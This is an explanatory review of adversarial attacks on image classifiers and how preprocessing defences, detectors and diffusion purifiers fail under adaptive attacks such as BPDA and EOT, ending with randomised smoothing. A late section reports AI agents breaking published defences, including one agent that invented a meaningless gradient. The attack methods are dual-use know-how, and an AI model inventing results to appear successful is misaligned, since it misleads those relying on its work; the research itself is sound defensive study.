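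On ImageNet, a 2 × 2 median filter restored the correct label for 72 per cent of DeepFool's images but only 28 per cent of the basic iterative method's. Both attacks made tiny changes. The iterative method moved no pixel value by more than about one grey level, while DeepFool moved some by about seven, although DeepFool's perturbation was only half as long in L2 (0.73 against 1.41). The network's average confidence in its wrong labels was 99.7 per cent after the iterative method and 79.6 per cent after DeepFool. An invisible perturbation can therefore survive smoothing if it takes the image far enough past the decision boundary.

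In the tests by Xu, Evans and Qi, the classifier's mistakes on DeepFool's images were unusually confident for that attack, which normally stops just past the decision boundary. They adjusted the attacks' settings where they could to produce confident mistakes. This probably explains why 8-bit storage didn't undo most of DeepFool's images in their tests, but did in the tests by Bu and colleagues. With its default settings, DeepFool should do even worse under a filter.

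Xu, Evans and Qi proposed using these filters to detect adversarial images, and didn't recommend any of them as a complete defence. Their detector runs the network on both the original and the filtered image and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which gives a total between 0 and 2. With several filters, it uses the largest total. It rejects the image if that total is above a threshold, which they set so that the detector would reject about 5 per cent of ordinary images.

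The detector finds an attack because the filter undoes it, so an attack that survives filtering is harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, the best combination of filters caught 55 per cent of the successful adversarial images from the basic iterative method, 77 per cent from DeepFool, and 84 and 89 per cent from the two versions of JSMA. On ImageNet, it caught 64 per cent from the basic iterative method and 79 per cent from DeepFool.

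### Rebuilding the image

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested JPEG at quality 75 alongside two methods that rebuild the image. In one of these, total variation minimisation, the defender randomly drops about half of the pixels. A program then looks for an image that matches the remaining pixels while keeping the differences between neighbouring pixels small, which tends to remove small isolated variations.

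Quilting discards the attacked pixels. It cuts the image into patches of 5 × 5 pixels and replaces each with a similar patch from a library of a million taken from ordinary photographs. The attacker can still influence the result, but only by changing which patches are selected.

Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet with several methods, including a ten-step iterative gradient sign attack and DeepFool. They scaled the perturbations up to set sizes, the largest about 8 per cent of the image's L2 norm. Their tables use 6 per cent, about 30 times the relative size DeepFool needed on GoogLeNet in its original tests. DeepFool's perturbations are no longer small when enlarged this way, and the resulting images should lie well past the decision boundary.

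When Guo and colleagues applied total variation minimisation or quilting to an ordinary ResNet-50, it labelled 30 to 40 per cent of attacked images correctly, compared with 76 per cent of unattacked images without a filter. Quilting remained effective as the perturbations grew, but it severely reduced accuracy on unattacked images. Much of the loss occurred because the network had not been trained on processed images, so they trained new networks on the output of each method. The table shows the accuracy of these new networks.

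| Method | Network the attacker used | No attack | Iterative attack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quilting | ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.1% | 65.6% | 65.2% |
| Both methods, averaged | ordinary ResNet-50 | 72.4% | 65.8% | 65.8% |
| Quilting | retrained ResNet-50 | 69.7% | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Total variation | retrained ResNet-50 | 66.3% | 41.0% | 44.7% |

DeepFool and the iterative attack do almost equally well in every row. The wide gap between minimum-change and fixed-budget attacks in the feature squeezing results nearly disappears when both get the same large perturbation size. DeepFool's usual weakness under smoothing therefore comes mostly from stopping at a small perturbation, and much less from the direction it moves the image.

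Accuracy with quilting falls from about 65 to 33 per cent when the attacker computes the perturbation on the retrained network. About half of the apparent protection in the first row therefore came from the attacker using a different network from the one under attack. In this harder test, Guo and colleagues found that JPEG and rounding to 8 levels were weak defences, even though the attacker still knew nothing about the preprocessing.

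All of these evaluations were static, as was usual at the time. Attacks computed through the preprocessing later defeated most such defences, but the evaluations still show which already-generated adversarial images a filter restores.

### Recent measurements

Results on newer networks are mixed. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) ran ten steps of PGD against two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. It then passed the attacked images through JPEG and several learned codecs, which are neural networks trained to compress images. The table gives accuracy after compression, with a PGD limit of 8 grey levels and an attacker unaware of the codec.

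| Codec | ResNet-50, no attack | ResNet-50, PGD | Transformer, no attack | Transformer, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 27.2% | 80.4% | 0.6% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 60.8% | 74.8% | 15.3% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 56.8% | 70.8% | 56.3% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 57.6% | 68.2% | 54.8% |

The codecs that reduce accuracy least on unattacked images also remove the least of the attack. Hyperprior keeps the most accuracy without an attack but loses the most under PGD. With ELIC, PGD lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only another 2.4 points, but the codec alone has already lowered it by about 20. In a related test, JPEG alone lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 80.6 to 71.5 per cent.

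JPEG protected ResNet-50 from PGD far better than it protected the transformer. At perturbation limits of 4 and 16 grey levels, ResNet-50 kept 65.7 and 49.5 per cent accuracy, while the transformer kept 36.9 and 1.7 per cent. The cause is uncertain because the two networks differ in both training and design, but the gap is large enough that a single survival rate for PGD under JPEG would be misleading. JPEG gives little protection against attacks that take it into account, which cut accuracy to about 5 per cent or less on both networks at all three limits tested.

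Results for other attacks vary as much. Morimoto and colleagues report that JPEG compression restored the correct label for 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack, but for none of the MNIST digits. The attack had changed the digits by about 13 grey levels per pixel on average, and the CIFAR-10 images by less than one. Against the basic iterative method on CIFAR-10, JPEG restored only 5 per cent, while Gaussian blur restored 32 per cent. Blur restored 28 per cent of Carlini and Wagner's images, so closeness to the boundary doesn't guarantee that every filter will restore the label. The filter also has to leave enough detail in a 32 × 32 pixel image for the network to recognise it.

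Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, compared filters on ResNet-50 and two smaller networks designed for phones and cameras. They used 500 images and only the fast gradient sign method, so their results are at best a rough guide to PGD. At the smallest limit, the filters restored these shares of the images that the attack had fooled:

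| Filter | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 16 levels | 52% | 16% |
| Gaussian blur, standard deviation 2 | 29% | 18% |
| Median, 5 × 5 | 22% | 13% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22% | 18% |

The attack's stated limit was well below half a grey level, so rounding pixel values to the nearest level should have erased the attack before any filter ran. The reported average distortion instead matches truncation, which lowers about half of the values by a full level. The attack was therefore larger than its stated limit.

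Mukta and colleagues attribute the difference between the networks to the smaller ones processing each colour or feature channel separately before combining them. *Feature Squeezing* had already tested filters on such a network, a MobileNet for ImageNet, although Mukta and colleagues describe their own test as the first. The filters in that earlier test also restored few images from the basic iterative method. On Mukta and colleagues' third network, EfficientNetB0, the filters restored less than 1 per cent of images at every limit. That result is doubtful because the measured distortion was enormous and never changed with the limit, which suggests that the test scaled the images incorrectly.

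Their figures for unattacked images are easier to trust because they don't depend on the attack. EfficientNetB0 labelled all 500 images correctly without a filter. Accuracy fell to 79.4 per cent after a 3 × 3 median filter and 55.2 per cent after a 5 × 5 one. It was 63.2 per cent after Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2, 84.2 per cent after JPEG compression at quality 75, and 80.4 per cent at quality 50.

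## Attacks computed through the preprocessing

A classifier is a function that takes an image and returns scores, and so is a fixed filter followed by a classifier. An attacker who knows the filter can therefore treat the two as a single network, and the chain rule gives the gradient of its margin:

∇[m(T(x))] = J(x)ᵀ · ∇m(T(x))

Here ∇m(T(x)) is the classifier's gradient at the filtered image. J(x) is the filter's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each filtered pixel changes with each original pixel. Multiplying by its transpose converts the gradient with respect to the filtered pixels into the gradient with respect to the original ones. Software does this automatically if the filter consists of differentiable operations, as it does for the layers of the network.

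For the four-pixel classifier behind a mean filter, the product gives the effective weights (4, 2.33, 1.67, 0). The table compares attacks computed on the classifier alone with attacks computed through the filter, with both margins measured after filtering.

| Attack | Change computed through the filter | Margin, static attack | Margin, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ limit of 2 | −2, −2, −2, 0 | −0.022 | −0.048 |
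| DeepFool, L2 | −0.64, −0.38, −0.27, 0 | +0.008 | −0.0003 |
| NewtonFool | −0.63, −0.37, −0.26, 0 | +0.008 | about 0 |
| JSMA, lowering one pixel | −128, 0, 0, 0 | −1.16 | −1.99 |

DeepFool now changes the label with a perturbation whose L2 size is 0.79 grey levels. Enlarging its original perturbation until it survived the filter would have taken about 1.2. The filter still offers some protection, since PGD reached a margin of −0.079 without it. With the filter, the absolute weights add up to 8 instead of 12, so each grey level of budget lowers the margin by a third less.

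Even the median filter fails against JSMA on this row. The static attack blackened the second pixel, and the filter removed that change. But the filter repeats the edge pixels, so the first pixel fills two of the three places in its own window. Blackening the first pixel therefore survives the filter and brings the margin to −1.49.

### Gradients for rounding and for random filters

Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same. The chain rule then returns zero for every pixel. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner dealt with this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* with a method they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real filter on the way forward but uses the Jacobian of a smooth stand-in g, chosen so that g(x) ≈ T(x), on the way back:

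∇[m(T(x))] ≈ J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇m(T(x))

A filter meant to preserve the picture returns something close to its input, so the simplest approximation of the filter is the identity, g(x) = x. The estimated gradient is then the classifier's gradient at the filtered image. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the approximation in the forward pass as well makes the attack much weaker or useless, because it no longer uses the real filter's output.

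For example, DeepFool's first step on the four-pixel row moves the second pixel by 0.46 of a grey level. Rounding erases this change, so the margin is still 0.015. With BPDA, the attack uses that margin and takes the same step again. The second pixel has now moved by 0.92, which rounds to a full level, while the other three still round back to 128. The label flips. The saved image differs from the original by one grey level in one pixel, which is the smallest change that can flip the label.

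The thermometer encoding defence shows how much vulnerability a poor gradient can hide. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that record which thresholds the value exceeds, so it is a form of quantisation. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of about 8 grey levels, its designers' attack left 50 per cent accuracy. BPDA, using a ramp in place of each jump on the backward pass, reduced accuracy to zero. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, BPDA reduced accuracy from the reported 80 per cent to 30. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50 per cent, so the encoding made the network less robust, probably because the network had trained against a weak attack.

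A random filter needs something else. If T differs at every run, one gradient describes only one draw. The attacker lowers the average margin instead, and since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

∇E[m(T(x))] = E[∇m(T(x))] ≈ (1/K) · Σ ∇m(Tᵢ(x))

where T₁ to T_K are K random draws of the filter. This is expectation over transformation (EOT). An attacker can combine it with BPDA when the random filter is also non-differentiable.

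### Why testers usually choose PGD

Any of the four attacks can use these gradients, however the attacker obtained them. But an estimated gradient can have roughly the right direction and a very inaccurate length. This doesn't hurt PGD, which uses only the gradient's signs under an L∞ limit and rescales the gradient under an L2 limit.

DeepFool and NewtonFool set their step size by dividing by the gradient's length. If the attacker uses the identity as the stand-in for the mean filter on the four-pixel row, a DeepFool step meant to bring the margin to zero closes only 45 per cent of the gap, and each later step closes only 45 per cent of what remains. The opposite error is worse. If the stand-in's gradient is a tenth as long as the true gradient, DeepFool moves ten times too far and never corrects the overshoot. Random draws add another error, because the noise left after averaging makes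 the gradient look longer than it is and so makes the steps too short.

JSMA needs only the order of the pixels' scores, but it then changes a pixel by up to the full range based on a gradient that describes small changes. The attacks also differ in how much computation they take. With 20 random draws, a PGD step takes 20 gradients, while a DeepFool step that considers ten classes takes 200.

Athalye and colleagues use PGD for L∞ limits and Carlini and Wagner's attack for L2, with 100 to 10,000 steps. They consider the choice of optimiser much less important than using many steps. They also suggest checking the gradients by running the attack with no limit on the perturbation. It should then succeed on every image, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty.

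### What happened to the published filters

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, Warren He and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's attack against feature squeezing. They attacked the correctly labelled images among 100 from MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10. They built the median filter into the network and computed gradients through it. For rounding, they ran the attack from many random starting points, rounded the image after every step to check whether it was mislabelled, and kept the smallest change that worked. The attack succeeded on every image in the table, so the results differ only in how much larger the perturbation had to be.

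| Images | Defence | Mean L2 size, no defence | Mean L2 size, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 levels | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| MNIST | median, 3 × 3 | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| MNIST | detector using both kinds of filter | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10 | median, 2 × 2 | 0.214 | 0.205 |
| CIFAR-10 | detector using both kinds of filter | 0.214 | 0.601 |

The median filter did not increase the change the attacker needed to make, although it had restored more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images attacked with DeepFool and JSMA when the attacker did not account for it. On MNIST, a 5 × 5 median filter halved the change needed, to 0.61, presumably because it damages thin pen strokes.

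Rounding did force the attack to make larger changes. He et al. call the resulting perturbations very small, which is fair for CIFAR-10, where 0.945 amounts to about 4 grey levels per value. But on MNIST, 4.76 amounts to about 43 grey levels per pixel. The CIFAR-10 figure for rounding is too high to be the true minimum, because the attack on the detector, which has to get past both filters, needed a smaller change than the attack on rounding alone.

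Athalye and colleagues tested Guo and colleagues' filters on 1,000 random ImageNet images, using Inception v3 and a random target label for each image. They used EOT against cropping and rescaling, BPDA with the identity function against JPEG and coarse rounding, and both together against total variation minimisation and quilting. The strongest defence had kept over 60 per cent accuracy against a static attack. Under the adaptive attack its accuracy fell to zero, and the classifier gave every image its target label.

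The perturbation's L2 norm was 1 per cent of the image's, a sixth of the size in Guo and colleagues' tables. For an image with a root mean square of 0.5, that is about 0.005 per value, or 1.3 grey levels, which matches the 0.005 in the results table of *Obfuscated Gradients*. The 0.05 in that paper's text looks like a mistake.

*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) repeated the result with its own implementations of six preprocessing defences, including JPEG, coarse rounding and total variation minimisation. After 50 rounds of BPDA, five of the six had less than 5 per cent accuracy.

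### If the attacker doesn't know the filter

Keeping the filter secret gives defenders some protection, since a real attacker may not know which one is in use. Athalye and colleagues concede that quilting may be stronger if the attacker lacks the details of the process. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) compared attacks that ignored the filter with attacks computed through it, on 60 web-shop pages that an AI agent had to read. With JPEG compression as the filter, the agent's accuracy was 40.0 per cent when the attacker ignored it and 8.3 per cent when the attack went through it. With random noise, the figures were 39.6 and 12.1 per cent. The samples are small, but the drops are far larger than the uncertainty.

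An attacker who can't find out which filter is used can still guess one and compute the attack through it. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed PGD images through one purifier, a filter based on a generative model, and submitted them to eight other defences, including a mean filter, JPEG and several newer purifiers. With an L∞ limit of 4 grey levels, the images fooled these defences 80.4 per cent of the time on average.

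The attacker in this test had the right classifier and lacked only the filter, which is the case the defenders' reply describes. The attacker's guess at the filter also has to be good, because images computed through a weak filter transferred poorly to strong purifiers. Keeping the filter secret therefore protects a system against attackers who ignore it or imitate it badly, but much less against one who prepares for preprocessing stronger than a blur.

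### If the filter is random

Guo and colleagues thought randomness "particularly crucial" to a strong defence because the attacker can't know the random choices in advance. Xie and colleagues also relied on randomness in 2018. Their defence enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and pads it at a random position to 331, which gives about 12,500 possible versions. Their strongest attack, computed over a small fixed set of versions, reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 32.8 per cent. They considered an attack over many more versions computationally impossible.

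EOT only needs to sample new versions at each step, not cover every one. It reduced accuracy to zero with an L∞ limit of about 8 grey levels, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabelled the image ten times out of ten.

*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks* proposes random filters that change the image so much that the identity approximates them poorly, and reports that they resist BPDA well. Such a result may reflect a weak attack. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that BPDA did worse with small networks trained to imitate each transformation than with the identity for all of them. The paper therefore recommends that designers of random defences use only differentiable transformations, so that others can test the defences properly.

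Randomness also lets an attacker succeed by resubmitting the same image. If an image fools the classifier one time in ten, an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that testing each image with a single draw misses this risk. It also finds that when different draws require different changes to the image, the average gradient used by EOT may not work for any of them, so a random filter can look stronger than it is.

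### If a detector rejects suspicious images

A detector sounds like a different kind of defence, but an attacker can fold it into the classifier as well. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, the attack on a group of three detectors does this with one extra class, "adversarial". If D(x) is the highest detector score, positive when any detector objects, the extra class gets the logit

(D(x) + 1) · max of zₖ(x) over all k

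When a detector flags an image, the extra class's logit exceeds every other logit, provided the largest of the others is positive, so the image is assigned to the extra class. The attacker runs an ordinary targeted attack towards any other wrong label, and a successful image fools the classifier and all three detectors. On CIFAR-10, this raised the mean L2 size of the perturbation from 0.11 to 0.18, or from about 0.5 to 0.8 of a grey level per colour value.

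The attack on the feature squeezing detector used gradients from two copies of the network, one with the median filter in front of it and one without, and accepted an image only when the detector's score was below its threshold. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had an average score of 0.168, which the detector treats as less suspicious than the 0.225 average for unattacked photographs.

### Purification with diffusion models

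Most current work on preprocessing uses diffusion models, generative networks that learn to turn noise into pictures by removing a little of it at a time. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, first mixes the incoming image with random noise:

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. The noise is meant to drown the perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the object in the picture.

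The whole chain is differentiable, but backpropagation has to store every step, which takes more memory than most graphics cards have. Testers therefore approximated the gradient, and the defence's apparent strength depended on which approximation they used. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8 grey levels. The later figures come from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026).

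| Tester | Gradient | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | numerical approximation | Auto-PGD | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | BPDA | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | numerical approximation | PGD with EOT | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | shortened denoising | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | shortened denoising | PGD with EOT | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | exact | PGD with EOT | 41.76% |

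The adjoint method, the numerical approximation, is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on how closely a solver retraces the denoising. Lee and Kim used fewer, larger denoising steps so that the whole chain fits in memory. Du and colleagues stored only the intermediate images and recomputed the rest during the backward pass. This roughly doubles the running time, but GPU memory use no longer grows with the number of steps.

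BPDA, which defeated JPEG and quilting, hardly works against diffusion purification. It treats the preprocessing as the identity function when computing gradients, which is reasonable for a filter that lets most of a perturbation through. A diffusion model returns a similar picture but redraws its fine detail, so much of a perturbation computed from the classifier's gradient probably never reaches the classifier. The same happened with an older purifier built on an energy-based model, another kind of generative network, which kept 49.8 per cent accuracy under BPDA but only 6.08 per cent when the attack used exact gradients.

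AutoAttack is also weaker than plain PGD against this defence, although it is usually stronger. Its standard form isn't designed for randomised defences. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) follows Lee and Kim's advice and uses PGD with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step, or 4,000 gradients per run. *ADBM* (2024) also stresses that a test needs enough steps and draws.

An accuracy of 42 per cent is well above zero but below the 75 per cent that the best network on RobustBench's leaderboard achieves under AutoAttack at the same limit. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 grey levels, Du and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy with a ResNet-50 to 22 per cent, from the 40.93 per cent first reported. They tested only 100 photographs on ImageNet and 510 images on CIFAR-10.

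How a tester counts success matters as much as the gradient. Du and colleagues purify each finished image 50 times and judge the combined prediction. Under this test, accuracy against an earlier attack, *DiffAttack* (2023), was 61.57 per cent rather than the 46.88 per cent originally reported, so careless counting can overstate the strength of an attack as well as a defence. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) assume the attacker can resubmit an image, and count the attack as successful if any of several purified copies is misclassified. They report accuracy below 17.19 per cent. This doesn't conflict with the first result, because the defender in *DiffBreak* must classify every purified copy correctly instead of combining the predictions.

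Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which neither noise nor denoising removes easily. It brought accuracy close to zero, even against a majority vote. The attack limits changes to the image by a perceptual measure instead of L∞, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others. *TARO* (2026) confirms that two standard purifiers keep 0.0 per cent accuracy under this attack, and reports that its own purifier does substantially better. Other groups will need to test that claim by attacking the purifier themselves.

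It is unclear how much of the remaining accuracy comes from cleaning the image. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gives the attacker the random draws in advance, which turns the purifier into a fixed filter. It concludes that these defences mostly rely on randomness to avoid the attack and cannot remove a perturbation aimed at them.

### AI agents as testers

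Adaptive attacks take skilled work, because the attacker has to work out a gradient for each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do this. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and has to return attacked versions within an L∞ limit, which is 8 grey levels for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The defence counts as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy by more than half. The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from published research and 24 tidy rewrites from a self-study course.

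The best single model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30 per cent of the research implementations and 79 per cent of the course versions. Several agents together broke 37 and 87 per cent. These scores are from mid-2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figures are best read as a lower bound on what such agents can do now.

In the benchmark's March 2025 preprint, the best agent on research code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22. A single gradient step worked on 13, and full PGD broke 11. Old software caused many of the failures, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow. When a defence ran but the agent couldn't find a gradient, the cause was almost always a non-differentiable component, the problem BPDA addresses. In one case the agent invented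 a gradient that returned the sum of the pixels.

When an agent breaks a defence, anyone can verify the result by running the defence on the adversarial images, but an agent's failure to do so is almost no evidence that the defence is robust.

### A guarantee within a radius

No amount of failed attacks proves that a filter is safe. Randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it in 2019, offers a proof instead. Despite the name, it doesn't blur the image. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies, classifies each one, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability p above one half under the noise, no perturbation with an L2 size below

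R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. A perturbation of length r shifts the cloud of noisy copies by r. The classifier that loses most from such a shift has a flat boundary at right angles to it, and for that classifier the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as r is less than R. The argument assumes nothing about the network or the attack, so knowing the defence doesn't help an attacker inside the radius.

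The noise serves the same purpose as in DiffPure, and averaging over nearby images is an old heuristic. *Adaptive and Diverse Techniques for Generating Adversarial Examples* (He, 2018) describes an attack that evaded one such defence, region classification, by searching for images that the classifier still mislabels after a few random shifts. Randomised smoothing differs because it gives the size of perturbation it can withstand and does not certify an image when p is too low.

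The certified sizes are small. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. Spread evenly over the image, that allows a change of about 1.5 grey levels per value on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.16 on an Inception v3 image. PGD with an L∞ limit of 4 grey levels can reach an L2 size of about 8 on the larger image, 25 times the radius. The program estimates p from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. It covers only the stability of the label, which may already be wrong.

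Researchers have combined this method with diffusion models, which remove the added noise before classification. Kassis and colleagues exclude such systems from their tests because certification takes thousands of noisy copies per image and perturbations beyond the radius can still be invisible. Both objections concern how useful the guarantee is in practice, and the proof still holds for any perturbation inside the radius.
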